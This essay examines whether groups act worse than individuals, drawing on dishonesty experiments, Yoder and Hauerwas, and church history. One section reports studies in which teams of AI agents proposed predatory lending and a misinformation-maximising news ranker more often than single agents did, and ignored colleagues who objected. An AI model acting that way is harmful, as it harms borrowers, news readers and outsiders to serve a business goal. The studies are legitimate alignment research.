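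In the most common task, two people each roll a die in private. The first reports a number to the second, who then rolls and reports as well. If the reported numbers match, each player earns that many euros, so a double six earns them six euros each. If the numbers differ, neither earns anything. Honest pairs would match one time in six and report a double six in about 3% of rounds. In the versions where both partners stood to gain equally, the second player reported a match 52% of the time on average, and pairs reported a double six in nearly 28% of rounds.

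Leib and colleagues compared results from different tasks on a scale from 0% (honest reporting) to 100% (lying as profitably as possible). Groups averaged about 36%, so they lied a good deal, but far less than they would have if they cared only about money.

Dishonesty spread between partners. Leib and colleagues called players brazen if they reported the most profitable outcome in every round, which is almost impossible by chance. When the first player was brazen, 68% of second players were brazen too, compared with 26% when the first player was not. Lying also increased over the rounds. The influence can also work in the other direction. In one experiment, pairs the researchers had classified as rule followers scored 16% on the scale, while pairs of rule violators scored 41%.

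Groups lied less when their lies harmed third parties, which is the result most relevant to how groups treat outsiders. In most of the experiments the lies cost only the experimenter, but in some they took money from other participants or from a charity. In those experiments, groups scored about 17 percentage points lower on lying, after Leib and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the studies. But the reduction came from tasks in which members reported separately and at the same time. When members gave one joint answer, as a committee does, harm to third parties made no detectable difference.

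Groups also lied less outside the laboratory, where the average score was 13%, compared with 47% inside it. Leib and colleagues suggest that people who sign up for laboratory studies may care more about money and less about seeming honest. However, most of the studies outside the laboratory still used a laboratory task, and few observed everyday behaviour. Groups with more women and groups with older members lied somewhat less, and groups of three lied about as much as groups of two.

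These averages don't show that groups are more dishonest than individuals, because the meta-analysis did not include people working alone. For that comparison, Leib and colleagues rely on three earlier experiments, which all found that people lie more when they collaborate. Their explanation is that people want both to help their partners and to think of themselves as honest, and that a group strengthens the wish to help. Niebuhr said something similar about patriots. Leib and colleagues add that concern for a visible victim can sometimes restrain the group.

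### Teams of AI agents

Researchers have recently run similar comparisons on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on their own, for example by writing code or sending messages. Unlike experiments on people, these can compare a lone agent with a team of copies of the same model, so any difference between them must come from how they work and not from the underlying model.

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Five of the eight researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested. In ten tasks, the agents acted as consultants to a client with a problem like one that had got a real company into trouble with American regulators. The other two tasks involved software.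 One program recommended news articles, and false stories attracted more views. The other decided which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, and treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

Another model graded the consultants' proposals for business value and adherence to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. Shen and colleagues measured the software by its results, such as the share of sepsis cases it missed. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business than single agents but worse on ethics, on average across the tasks.

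The single agent and the team differed most when a bank asked how to make more profit from consumer loans. In a shorter account of the work, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent declined to target the most profitable borrowers, because that would be predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. On scales from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

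Single agents refused more tasks than teams did, and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but this explains only part of the difference between them. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, 78% of the gap remained. They also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. These raters agreed that the teams' proposals were less ethical, giving them an average score of 0.38, compared with 0.72 for single agents' proposals.

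The messages between agents suggest two reasons. Because the work was divided, an agent responsible for financial projections, for example, dealt only with those, and nobody told it to consider the borrowers. When agents with broader roles raised objections, the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent that had designed a balanced way to rank news articles approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation without pointing out that the two conflicted.

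Niebuhr observed that groups mistake criticism for disunity, and the treatment of the objecting agents resembles this. But he traced the selfishness of groups to wounded vanity, money and devotion to a cause. The agents had no salaries to protect and no nation to be proud of, although their instructions gave them a business goal. Dividing a task and leaving out those who object may therefore be enough to make a group behave worse than its members would on their own. If that is also true of people, moral education of individuals would not solve the problem, but changing how the group works might.

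The result does not hold for every model. When Shen and colleagues repeated the tests with the later Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and almost disappeared on the sepsis task. On the news task, both single agents and teams improved, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14. Shen and colleagues found no general gap with OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams, and GPT-5-mini had trouble following the email format, so its teams were not very useful. Varying the size and structure of the teams made little difference. The researchers designed the tasks to bring business and ethics into conflict, so the results do not show how often teams of agents misbehave in ordinary work.

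A group's judgements can also differ from those its members make alone without being more selfish. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six language models moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model rated how acceptable the act was, first alone and then after six rounds of discussion with one or two copies of itself. In dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. It made no significant difference when the harm was indirect, as in flipping a switch. The effect varied by model, and with GPT-4.1 it appeared only in groups of three.

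Groups of people shift in the same direction when they discuss such dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues cite research that attributes the human shift to greater attention to consequences. The models instead either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill one person to save five will consider these groups morally worse. But the groups are not more selfish, since the agents gain nothing. Greater impartiality towards strangers is also close to what Niebuhr thought groups could not achieve.

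In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how the number of agents affects a game in which two agents at a time choose between two words, such as "his" and "her", and gain points if they choose the same one. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. Over many rounds, the population usually settles on a single word. The researchers tested eleven word pairs with four models, using simulations based on each model's measured responses so that they could study very large populations.

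Interaction sometimes strengthened single agents' preference for a word, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where they had almost none. For instance, agents built on Meta's Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" when alone, but populations of six or more settled on "gay". Larger populations were more predictable, and above a certain size, those that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

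This effect of size is much stronger than the one McGlynn and colleagues found among students, but the two studies measured different things. Flint and colleagues caution that the bias they measured is internal to the coordination task and does not correspond directly to a conflict with human values. No outsider gains or loses when a population settles on a word. Their study supports the view that a group's behaviour cannot be inferred from its members' preferences, but it does not show whether groups behave better or worse.

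### From laboratory groups to lasting communities

Most of the human groups in these experiments lasted less than an afternoon. Wildschut and Insko never counted the votes of their groups of ten, so those hardly existed as groups. The members were mostly students who had no history together, no leaders and no rules except those the experimenter gave them.

In one respect this makes the results more impressive. Niebuhr's evidence came mostly from nations, which have many ways to command loyalty, but the experiments show that groups can behave selfishly without any of them. A shared payoff and the prospect of answering to one another can be enough to make a few strangers treat outsiders worse. Participants were also assigned at random, so the groups did not simply attract competitive people.

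But a group without traditions also has no standards of its own. The women at Southampton had to guess what their partners wanted, and many guessed it was to win. Members of a religious order or a medical association have learned what their community expects. If that community expects fairness to outsiders, the pressure that made the students more competitive might make these members more generous than they would be alone. The results for Gelfand and Realo's negotiators and for the pairs of rule followers give some reason to think so. None of the experiments described here tested a group whose members had long been taught to put outsiders first.

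Most of the prisoner's dilemma experiments described here had only one round, so the other side could not respond. Chester Insko and colleagues found in 2001 that the discontinuity effect is smaller when groups expect to meet again. A firm that depends on its neighbours or a country that trades with another has reason to be careful, so single-round experiments probably exaggerate how badly such groups behave. The prospect of future dealings offers little protection to people who cannot retaliate, such as villagers downstream of a factory that sells its goods abroad. Bad habits also have more time to spread in a lasting group, as they did between partners in the dice game. Other experiments show that groups keep cooperating internally when members can punish free riders, but better internal organisation may also make a group better at exploiting others.

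Wildschut and Insko recommend studying groups that exist outside the laboratory. To test Niebuhr's thesis directly, researchers could recruit members of an established congregation or professional body and have them decide how to treat the same outsiders, once alone and once together, with the same amount at stake for each person. Comparing their decisions with those of groups of strangers would show whether the community's traditions made a difference.

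## Yoder and Hauerwas on the church as a different kind of group

Two American theologians, John Howard Yoder and Stanley Hauerwas, thought the church could differ from the groups Niebuhr described because a congregation may spend generations teaching its members how to treat strangers. Both wanted the church to be a counter-community, a group that deliberately lives by different standards from the society around it. Yoder accepted most of what Niebuhr wrote about nations and classes but offered the church as an exception. Hauerwas doubted that there is any moral individual, formed apart from groups, to compare a group with. Yoder's argument depends on churches actually behaving well, but the core of Hauerwas's could be sound even if most churches behaved badly.

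### Yoder's counterexample

Yoder (1927–1997) was a Mennonite. Mennonites descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who baptised only people old enough to choose it, and have traditionally refused to fight in wars. Yoder sexually abused women, and Meade (2021), in *The Peace Church and the Spirit of Liberation*, argues that readers cannot cleanly separate his theology from that abuse. Niebuhr had called pacifism irrelevant and irresponsible, and Harder (2007) describes the effort to refute Niebuhr as one of the main threads of Yoder's work.

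Yoder made his case in *Peace Without Eschatology?* (1954) and *Reinhold Niebuhr and Christian Pacifism* (1955). Together they give the following argument:

1. Nations and classes tend to make their members less loving than they would be on their own, because loyalty to such a group means taking its side against others.
2. The church belongs to no single nation or class, since its members come from many.
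3. People join it by committing themselves to follow Jesus, who told his followers to love their enemies. Loyalty to the church should therefore not set them against outsiders.
4. Members correct one another when they break this commitment, and the Holy Spirit makes them able to change.
5. So belonging to the church need not make people less loving, and it may make them more so.

Yoder concluded that the church, which Christians call the body of Christ, is not less moral than its members, and that Niebuhr's thesis fails in the case that matters most for Christian ethics. Schlabach (2002) reports in *The Christian Witness in the Earthly City* that Yoder called the church a "supernational society" and credited Niebuhr with making Christians take sin seriously again. But Yoder objected that Niebuhr neglected what Christians believe overcomes sin, including the resurrection, the church and the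 work of the Holy Spirit. Niebuhr partly admitted this, writing in an autobiographical essay that it took him a long time to pay as much attention to grace as to sin.

Other Christians who shared Niebuhr's view of nations made a similar objection. Pyne (2022), in *The New Man and Immoral Society*, calls Niebuhr largely correct about group pride but thinks he overlooked the apostle Paul's claim in Ephesians that Christ makes two hostile peoples, Jews and Gentiles, into "one new man". Pyne stresses that neither people had to give up its customs, so the church was both Jewish and Gentile. He also points out that Niebuhr recommended religious humility and education as remedies for racial pride in 1948, though he had dismissed both as inadequate in 1932.

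Yoder knew that many churches did not fit his second premise. He thought the state's task was to keep a "tolerable balance of egoisms", a phrase he borrowed from Niebuhr, while the church's was to ask its members to give up egoism altogether. Following the historian Herbert Butterfield, he compared the state's task to building a cathedral. Gravity pulls stones down, but an architect can arrange them so that their weight holds the building up.

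In Yoder's account, churches lost sight of this difference in the fourth century, when the emperor Constantine and the bishops began to support each other. The church then had an interest in the existing order. Since nearly everyone was now a Christian by baptism, it also had to teach an ethic that nearly everyone could follow. Yoder thought that once Christians accepted that God was on the side of an empire, nations could make the same claim, and later so could classes and parties. In a passage that resembles Niebuhr's own writing, he compared two foreign ministers of his day, the American John Foster Dulles and the Soviet Vyacheslav Molotov. Each was sure that the other side was the aggressor, and each excused his own side's injustices as a response to the enemy.

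Yoder also argued that the word "sectarian", which critics applied to small churches, really belonged to churches that tied themselves to a state, because those churches divided Christians along national lines. He thought Anabaptists, Quakers, Moravians and Open Brethren had been truer to a universal church, since they had no such ties and travelled widely as missionaries.

However, his second premise is weaker than it looks, because crossing national borders removes only one division between insiders and outsiders. A company with staff in forty countries has little reason to favour any one nation, but it may still cheat its customers. A worldwide church has property, a reputation and a creed to defend, and it may treat unbelievers or former members as harshly as a nation treats foreigners.

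The argument depends more heavily on the third premise. In *John Howard Yoder on The Church as Witness to Peace*, Yoder recalls Jesus's teaching that the children of God love their enemies, while other people tend to love only their friends. If a group really organised itself around that teaching, its members' devotion would make it more generous to outsiders, the reverse of the effect Niebuhr attributes to patriotism.

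Admission by commitment makes it hard to test whether a church improves its members. A church that admits only people who promise to love their enemies may attract those who were already unusually kind, and if it expels persistent offenders, its members' average conduct improves even if no one changes. Better evidence would come from people whose treatment of outsiders changed after they joined, or from those who grew up in the church and did not choose it.

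### The five practices

In *Body Politics* (1992), Yoder describes five practices he finds in the New Testament. He presents them as ordinary social processes that people outside the church can understand and even copy. Each practice bears on something Niebuhr blamed for the selfishness of groups, though Yoder did not write the book as a point-by-point reply to him.

Yoder calls one practice "binding and loosing", after a passage in Matthew's gospel. A member who sees another do wrong first speaks to that person alone, then returns with one or two others if this fails, and finally brings the matter before the congregation. The aim is to win the person back. The conversation can also change the rule, because the accused member may argue that the act was not wrong, and the congregation then has to decide. The practice gives a group a regular way to examine its own standards, which Niebuhr thought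 groups lacked. It also reverses the pressure that made the women in the Southampton experiment more competitive, since members of such a church would expect to be blamed for being selfish.

Yoder understands baptism as bringing people into a community where nation, class and sex no longer determine a person's standing. He relies on Paul's statement that in Christ there is neither Jew nor Greek, slave nor free, male nor female. Baptism is meant to give people an identity that matters more to them than their nation. They then need its victories less as a source of pride, and they have a reason to refuse when it asks them to harm others.

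The third practice is breaking bread together. Yoder argues that before the Lord's Supper became a ceremony, it was an actual meal and an economic act, in which the first Christians who had food fed those who had none. This weakens the financial motive that Niebuhr saw in nations and ruling classes, since people who share what they have gain less from their group's privileges. But members share mostly with each other, so the practice counts against Niebuhr's thesis only if the congregation also feeds outsiders.

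Yoder takes the name of the next practice, "the fullness of Christ", from the letter to the Ephesians. He holds that every member has a gift the community needs, and he rejects having a single religious specialist do the important work while the rest watch. Niebuhr's patriots make sacrifices for their nation without asking what it does with those sacrifices. Fewer people can do this in a group where many share in leading.

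Finally, under what Yoder calls "the rule of Paul", anyone in a meeting may speak and the others weigh what they hear. He bases this on Paul's instructions to the church at Corinth and sees a similarity between such meetings and democracy. People who expect objections at a meeting are less likely to mistake criticism for disunity, but they may still miss an error that suits everyone present. For example, if a congregation's building stands on land that its founders took from others, the people with the most reason to object are not at the meeting.

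That limitation affects all five practices, because they depend on members to notice what is wrong. Meade argues that Yoder was better at explaining how the church speaks to the world than how it might learn from it, and that he paid too little attention to power within the church. A private conversation between two members is fair only if neither has much power over the other. A student who accuses a famous teacher, or a parishioner who accuses a pastor, risks far more than the person she accuses. Meade connects this neglect of power with Yoder's own abuse of women and the cover-up that followed. The practices might work better if congregations let outsiders bring complaints and let people who fear an offender go directly to someone independent.

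### Niebuhr's reply that Christians are still sinners

Niebuhr had answered an earlier generation of pacifists in *Why the Christian Church Is Not Pacifist* (1940). Ceadel notes in *Christian Pacifism in the Era of Two World Wars* that Niebuhr had himself become a pacifist and then given it up between the wars.

Niebuhr agreed with pacifists about what Jesus taught. McKeogh explains that, for Niebuhr, selfless love means never harming anyone, so even a person who reluctantly uses the least possible force against a murderous aggressor incurs guilt. But Niebuhr thought the main message of Christianity was forgiveness for people who fail to keep the command to love, rather than the command itself, and he counted Christians among them. In Niebuhr's view, God's grace gives Christians some power to do better but never frees them from self-interest during their lives, so a church that claims to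 have escaped sin has misunderstood its own faith.

Niebuhr divided pacifists into two kinds. Some, including medieval ascetics and followers of Menno Simons, after whom the Mennonites are named, tried to live by perfect love without offering it as a policy for governments. He valued them as a reminder that ordinary politics falls short. He objected to modern pacifists who believed that love would succeed politically if enough people tried it. He ridiculed the idea that Hitler would not have dared to attack Poland if 30% of British men had been conscientious objectors instead of 2%.

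Yoder held that nonresistance (refusing to meet evil with force) is right even when it fails, because it anticipates God's final victory. He also thought that Niebuhr had underestimated how far the Holy Spirit changes people in this life. Schlabach adds that Yoder did not consider this change complete, so he and Niebuhr agreed that Christians remain sinners but disagreed about how much they improve.

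The distinction matters because Niebuhr's thesis compares groups with individuals. If all Christians are sinners, then no church is perfect, but this does not imply that a church is worse than its members would be without it. In the same way, a hospital is full of sick people, but most of them are better off there than at home. The 1940 essay therefore refutes the claim that the church is free of sin, but not Yoder's more modest claim.

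Niebuhr had a reason to think religious groups might be worse than others. In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, his major work of the 1940s, he argues that pride is most dangerous when people claim God's authority for their own interests. A trade union that wants higher wages knows it is bargaining, but a church that wants more influence may sincerely believe that God wants it too, and so find self-criticism harder. In remarks that *Time* reported in *What Price Unity?*, Niebuhr said the church celebrates its order, theology and liturgy without seeing "the perils of corruption in all of them", and called the traditional churches too patronising towards the sects that protested against their order.

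Yoder agreed with Niebuhr about churches that serve a state. He believed that only repentance stops people from placing all the sin on the other side, and that it gives Christians an objectivity others lack. But he added that "not many Christians" combine repentance with forgiveness. By his own estimate, then, most Christians lack the self-criticism that his exception for the church depends on.

### The charge of irresponsibility

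Critics reply that even a church that keeps its members from harming anyone may fail outsiders by leaving them undefended. *Christian Faith and the World Crisis*, a statement against pacifism, objects that pacifists confuse one person's self-sacrifice with a policy of submitting to injustice, under which other people lose their lives. It contrasts them with medieval perfectionists, who did not let even their own families suffer for their ideals.

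Niebuhr had already debated this with his brother, the theologian H. Richard Niebuhr, in the magazine *Christian Century* in 1932, after Japan invaded Manchuria. Richard argued that apparently doing nothing could sometimes be fruitful, because small groups of Christians in many nations would slowly prepare for something better while trusting God to act in history. Reinhold found this incoherent because his brother trusted God to bring justice out of history's brutal forces, but would not let Christians use the same forces to achieve a little justice now.

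Yoder took this charge more seriously than any argument for war drawn from the Bible. In Yoder's own summary of the case against him, a Christian may turn the other cheek when he is the one attacked, but has a duty to protect good neighbours from bad ones. He thought that the case depends on four assumptions, and he rejected them all:

- People should love their family, friends and compatriots more than their enemies.
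- An aggressor's life is worth less than that of the person he attacks.
- Killing an aggressor to prevent evil can be an act of love.
- Letting evil happen is as blameworthy as committing it.

He also objected on practical grounds that nobody can reliably predict whether a war will prevent more evil than it causes, and that self-interest distorts the estimate. He thought that churches which accept war as a last resort end up approving whichever war their own country is preparing for. He had seen something like this in the Swiss theologian Karl Barth's lectures in 1950–51. For most of an hour, Barth condemned nearly every cause for which people have fought and called pacifism "almost infinitely right". His students grew uneasy, then relaxed and applauded when he allowed that Switzerland might fight to defend itself. Yoder reports that people who knew Barth's views only vaguely went on thinking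 that he was not opposed to war.

Yoder thought Christians should engage governments by condemning injustices one at a time and proposing remedies that officials could accept. He did not reject domestic or United Nations police action on principle, provided that safeguards kept it from becoming something more. Late in his career, he cited the Jews of the diaspora as evidence that a minority can be useful without holding power. The prophet Jeremiah had told the exiles in Babylon to seek the peace of the city where they lived, and according to Schlabach, Yoder saw later Jewish communities as contributing to many societies without ruling any of them.

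This is a good answer to the charge that his church would do nothing for anyone else. It is a weaker answer when people need protection by force. If police officers outside the church keep its neighbours safe, the church's clean record depends partly on work it asks its own members not to do.

The dispute also complicates the test of whether a group treats outsiders better than its members would alone, because an attacker and his victim may both be outsiders. Suppose a man would fight to save a stranger, but holds back because of his church's teaching. The church has made him gentler towards the attacker but less useful to the victim. Whether it has made him more moral depends mainly on whether letting evil happen is as bad as committing it, which is Yoder's fourth assumption, and no record of how churches behave can settle that question.

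### Hauerwas on where moral individuals come from

Hauerwas taught alongside Yoder at the University of Notre Dame before moving to Duke University. Gaessler (2006), in *Contrasting John Howard Yoder and Stanley Hauerwas on Being the Church*, notes that Hauerwas names Yoder as a key influence. Hauerwas's distinctive argument concerns virtue, and he developed it in *A Community of Character* (1981) and *The Peaceable Kingdom* (1983).

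Hauerwas argues that most moral conduct comes from character, not from separate decisions. A woman who finds a wallet in the street and returns it may not deliberate at all. She sees lost property where another person would see free money. Hauerwas adds that nobody learns to see this way alone. The woman learned it from people who corrected her, praised her and gave her examples to imitate. Those people had learned from a community what honesty requires and why it matters, largely through the community's stories about itself. He concludes that no moral individual exists before the group and then enters it, because families, churches, schools and nations form each person's conscience.

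*A Community of Character* illustrates this with Richard Adams's novel *Watership Down*, in which a band of rabbits leaves home and visits several warrens. In one warren, the rabbits are large, healthy and well mannered. A farmer leaves food for them but also sets snares. The rabbits have agreed never to ask where a missing rabbit has gone, and they have lost interest in the old tales about a rabbit hero who survives by his wits. For Hauerwas, a community that stops telling the truth about its situation loses the virtues it would need to change it.

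The example shows that he does not think communities are good as such. Even if all virtues come from groups, most groups may fail to teach virtue, just as most violin teachers may be poor even though every good violinist had a teacher. A gang teaches loyalty and courage. A group may also teach its members to be honest in private and then deceive its customers when it acts as a group. Schlabach quotes a passage from *The Peaceable Kingdom* in which Hauerwas is as severe as Niebuhr. Hauerwas describes circles of friends as "a conspiracy of intimacy" that protects each person's illusions, and he thinks people fear strangers because strangers may challenge those illusions.

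Hauerwas's premises about character are plausible, but they do not refute Niebuhr's thesis. Niebuhr compares how the same person behaves as a neighbour and as a citizen, and he can accept that society formed that person's character, for example that his parents taught him kindness. But if Hauerwas is right that families and congregations produce the decency people show in private, then Niebuhr was really contrasting the influence of small, close groups with that of large, powerful ones, and "moral man" would be a misleading name for somebody whom a good group had brought up.

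When Niebuhr warns that moral education may only feed a nation's ambitions, Hauerwas would ask who does the teaching. A nation that trains its citizens in self-sacrifice will probably train them to make sacrifices for the nation, while a church with a different story might teach them when to refuse. Niebuhr mentions the rebel who is better than the standards of his society but does not explain where such people come from. Hauerwas suggests that they usually belong to another community as well.

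Hauerwas carried the argument further in *With the Grain of the Universe* (2001), his Gifford Lectures on William James, Niebuhr and Barth. He argues that Niebuhr described human sin and hope in terms that a secular liberal could accept, and so left the church with nothing essential to do. The dissertation *On Being the Church in the United States* (1990) similarly finds that Niebuhr drew no sharp line between the church and the liberal world, though it finds his idea of justice more egalitarian than the usual liberal one. This criticism helps explain why the church plays such a small part in *Moral Man and Immoral Society*. But neglecting the church does not make Niebuhr's observations about nations and other groups less accurate.

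The Jewish philosopher David Novak defended Niebuhr against these lectures in *Defending Niebuhr from Hauerwas* (2012). The dispute matters beyond theology because Niebuhr's thesis is about all human groups, and people who do not share his faith can check it against what they know of their own nations and professions. Hauerwas tends to suggest that people can see the moral life truthfully only from within the Christian story. If he is right, it would be harder for people outside that story to check the thesis.

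### Whether Hauerwas recommends withdrawal

James Gustafson, another American theologian, made a related objection in *The Sectarian Temptation* (1985). He thought Hauerwas's approach isolates Christians in two ways. If they judge everything by their own story, scientists and others outside the church can never correct them. And if their main task is to be a faithful community, they will take little part in the politics and professions where other people need them. Gustafson warned that this isolation would reduce God to the god of one tribe.

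Yoder had used almost the same image against his opponents, comparing churches that bless their nation's wars to ancient peoples whose god existed to keep the tribe united and prosperous. Gustafson objects that a counter-community may also treat God this way. It can reject nationalism and still come to regard its own survival and purity as the purpose of history. In Niebuhr's terms, a group that had defined itself by opposing collective egoism would then be practicing it.

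Hauerwas replied that he had never asked Christians to withdraw. He wanted them to take part in public life as Christians, choosing their activities and refusing any that require violence. A Christian might run a school or treat the sick without agreeing to fight. He thought Gustafson had assumed rather than proved that anyone who will not use force has left politics. He also denied that Christian beliefs are immune to criticism, because one can ask what kind of people they produce.

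Hauerwas answers the charge about politics well. Many groups that refuse military service do a great deal for their neighbours, and selective participation is not withdrawal. His answer to the charge about knowledge is less complete. If outsiders may judge the church by the people it produces, they need a standard that they did not learn from the church, and he says little about where they would get it. If they have no such standard, a congregation can always reply that its critics do not understand what it is trying to do, which Niebuhr would recognise as a group protecting itself from criticism.

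### Actual churches and the church as it ought to be

Both men move between describing churches and saying what the church is called to be. Yoder names Quakers and Moravians as real examples, but he also describes the church as a people whose only purpose is love. Hauerwas once contrasted Sneem, an Irish village whose Catholic life he admired because so much of it was obligatory, with Second Baptist Church in Houston, which he considered the product of a commercial civilisation. So by his own account, an actual church may form its members badly. Siggelkow writes in *Toward An Apocalyptic Peace Church* that Hauerwas's work has helped to inspire pastors, a "neo-monasticism" movement and a network called the Ekklesia Project.

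Churches that behave badly pose a problem for Yoder's view. In 1534 a group of Anabaptists seized the German city of Münster and ruled it by force. Yoder says that this was not consistent Anabaptism but a return to Constantine's error, and he points out that nonresistant Anabaptists condemned it. Their condemnation is evidence that the movement could criticise itself. But if no violent church qualifies as a true church, no event could count against his view.

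Gaessler's definition of the church shows how easily this can happen. He counts as members only those who have committed themselves to follow Jesus, and adds that some people may take a deep part in a congregation's life without belonging to the church. This may be sound theology, since it rests on Jesus's parable of wheat and weeds growing in the same field, but it fails as a reply to Niebuhr because it makes the church good by definition. A patriot could defend his country in the same way by saying that citizens who support an unjust war are not true citizens.

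Yoder's argument can avoid this if his readers define the church by features that anyone can observe. They could choose congregations that recruit across national and ethnic lines, admit only people who choose to join, have a working procedure for correcting members and leaders, and let everyone speak. They would have to make the selection before looking at how the congregations had treated outsiders, and keep those that had treated them badly in the sample. If Yoder is right, members should treat outsiders better when they act with their congregation than when they act alone, and these congregations should treat outsiders better than churches without these features do. If they do no better, the practices do not have the effect Yoder hoped for, whatever their value as worship.

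Such a result would not refute the claim that the church ought to live this way. Yoder says that nonresistance is right whether or not it works, and a duty that people neglect is still a duty. But Niebuhr's thesis is about how groups behave, so a duty that churches neglect is not a counterexample to it. Hauerwas comes close to accepting this in *With the Grain of the Universe*, where he argues that Christians cannot show their convictions to be true without witnesses, people whose lives would make no sense if those convictions were false. He took the title from Yoder, who wrote that people who bear crosses are working with the grain of the universe.

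Deciding between Yoder and Niebuhr requires cases in which a church could protect outsiders only by risking its property, its legal standing or its members' lives. A congregation that welcomes visitors and collects money for famine relief sacrifices little, and may be doing no more than its members would do privately.

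## How churches have acted when conscience was costly

Quakers in colonial Pennsylvania stood to lose valuable property if they gave up slavery. Dutch Christians who hid Jews during the German occupation risked prison and death. Mennonite officials who learned of Yoder's sexual abuse had their church's reputation to protect, and white American congregations that welcomed Black members could expect some white members to leave. These churches behaved very differently, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

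### How the Quakers gave up slavery

Niebuhr thought the Quakers had kept the spirit of love purer than the large churches had, but many Quakers in Pennsylvania owned slaves for most of a century. Their local meetings sent representatives to Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, the central body for Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The Yearly Meeting made decisions by waiting for a "sense of the meeting", a general agreement that its judgement reflected God's will, rather than by majority vote. The harshest penalty for a member was disownment, which meant expulsion from the Society of Friends.

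*Quakers and Slavery* (Soderlund, 1985) follows these Quakers from 1688 to 1780 and contrasts the leaders who resisted abolition with the members who demanded it. In 1688 four men from the Germantown meeting objected that the slave trade encouraged theft and adultery and broke the Golden Rule. The Yearly Meeting refused to consider their paper, saying it could not outlaw a trade in which Quakers elsewhere took part. In 1711 the Chester meeting asked for a rule against buying imported slaves. According to Soderlund, it was the first organised body in America to agree that the slave trade was wrong and that discipline should end it. The Yearly Meeting referred the question to London Quakers, who admitted that the trade violated the Golden Rule but would not forbid their members to take part.

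Chester tried again in 1715, and the Yearly Meeting told members to stop judging one another for keeping slaves. A year later it advised them not to buy newly imported slaves, to avoid offending those who objected, but added that this was "only caution and not Censure".

Soderlund's description of the leadership helps explain the delay. The men who guided the Yearly Meeting in the 1730s also led the colony's government and commerce. Most were wealthy, and many owned slaves. They controlled what Quakers could print, and until 1753 the overseers of the press blocked every antislavery paper. A member who published one anyway could be disowned for breaking unity. Philadelphia Quakers threatened to disown William Southeby after he published without permission. The Quakers of Newport, Rhode Island, disowned John Farmer, an English visitor who wanted Quakers to free all their slaves, and in 1718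 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting upheld the condemnation of his writings.

The best-known rebel was Benjamin Lay, who came to the Yearly Meeting of 1738 with a sword and a hollow book that held a bladder of red juice. He told the slaveholders that they might as well stab their slaves through the heart, then ran the sword through the book, splashing the people nearby. The meeting publicly repudiated him. For decades the Quakers treated their best critics as troublemakers, as Niebuhr would have expected.

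Reformers took control of the Yearly Meeting in the early 1750s. John Woolman had worked patiently within it, talking with slaveholders and accepting the meeting's judgment while it went against him. Christian History Institute's *Seeking freedom* describes how his ally Anthony Benezet combined appeals to scripture with facts from the reports of explorers and slave traders. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting decided to bar members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business, and sent visitors to persuade the remaining owners to free their slaves. In 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who would not do so. Soderlund writes that Quakers freed most of their slaves in the late 1770s.

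For about sixty years a few Quakers pressed a reluctant Society to act against slavery, and after 1758 the Society pressed the members who lagged behind. Disownment alone could have rid the Society of slaveholders without freeing anyone. Owners could also have kept their membership by selling their slaves, but the earlier penalty for selling discouraged that. The number of people the Quakers freed suggests that the discipline changed what members did as well as who belonged.

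When a Quaker slave owner freed his slaves only because his meeting insisted, the group was better than the individual, and the people who benefited were mostly outsiders. This is evidence against Niebuhr's claim about "every human group". It is harder to say that the Quakers as a body were better than their members, because those who owned no slaves gave up no property by supporting abolition, and Soderlund's account does not show how many of the owners would have freed their slaves without pressure.

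The reform also had limits. Soderlund argues that the abolitionists won only after diluting their goals to gain wider support, and that they left later campaigners a gradual, paternalistic and segregationist model. Probably none of them considered Black people the social equals of white people. Haverford College's *Direct Ties* reports that people freed in Pennsylvania often became indentured servants and kept living with their former owners. But some Quakers paid freed people for their work while enslaved, and Quaker committees checked that employers settled their accounts. These Quakers accepted that they owed a debt to people they had wronged, which is more than Niebuhr expected from a propertied group.

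### Dutch churches that hid Jews

The Quakers who set policy had decades to change their minds, but churches in the occupied Netherlands had to act quickly and in secret. About 27% of the country's 140,000 Jews survived the occupation, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France, according to the political science site Good Authority. Within the Netherlands, survival rates differed greatly between neighbouring towns.

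*Protectors of Pluralism* (Braun 2019) begins with Almelo and Borne, two Dutch textile towns about five kilometres apart with similar populations and long-established Jewish communities. In Almelo, two Catholic chaplains sheltered Jews in their church and then placed them with trusted parishioners, and 42% of the town's Jews survived. Borne had three Catholic congregations but no successful Catholic rescue network, and 22% survived. The churches belonged to the same denomination and diocese, but Catholics were a minority in Almelo and a majority in Borne.

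Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, had already tested whether this was a general pattern, using records that covered 93% of Dutch Jews. He mapped where each person lived before the deportations, identified who escaped, and compared Jews who lived near minority churches with those who did not. According to Good Authority's summary, living near a Catholic church in mainly Protestant areas increased the rate of evasion by more than 20%. Protestant churches had a similar effect in Catholic areas. The book repeats the analysis for Belgium, where Catholics were the majority everywhere, and finds the same pattern for Protestants.

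Minority churches might have stood in more tolerant towns, so Braun compared Jews within the same municipality. He also used the spread of Catholicism from Delft, a centre of missionary work, because it affected where Catholic minorities lived for reasons unconnected with the war.

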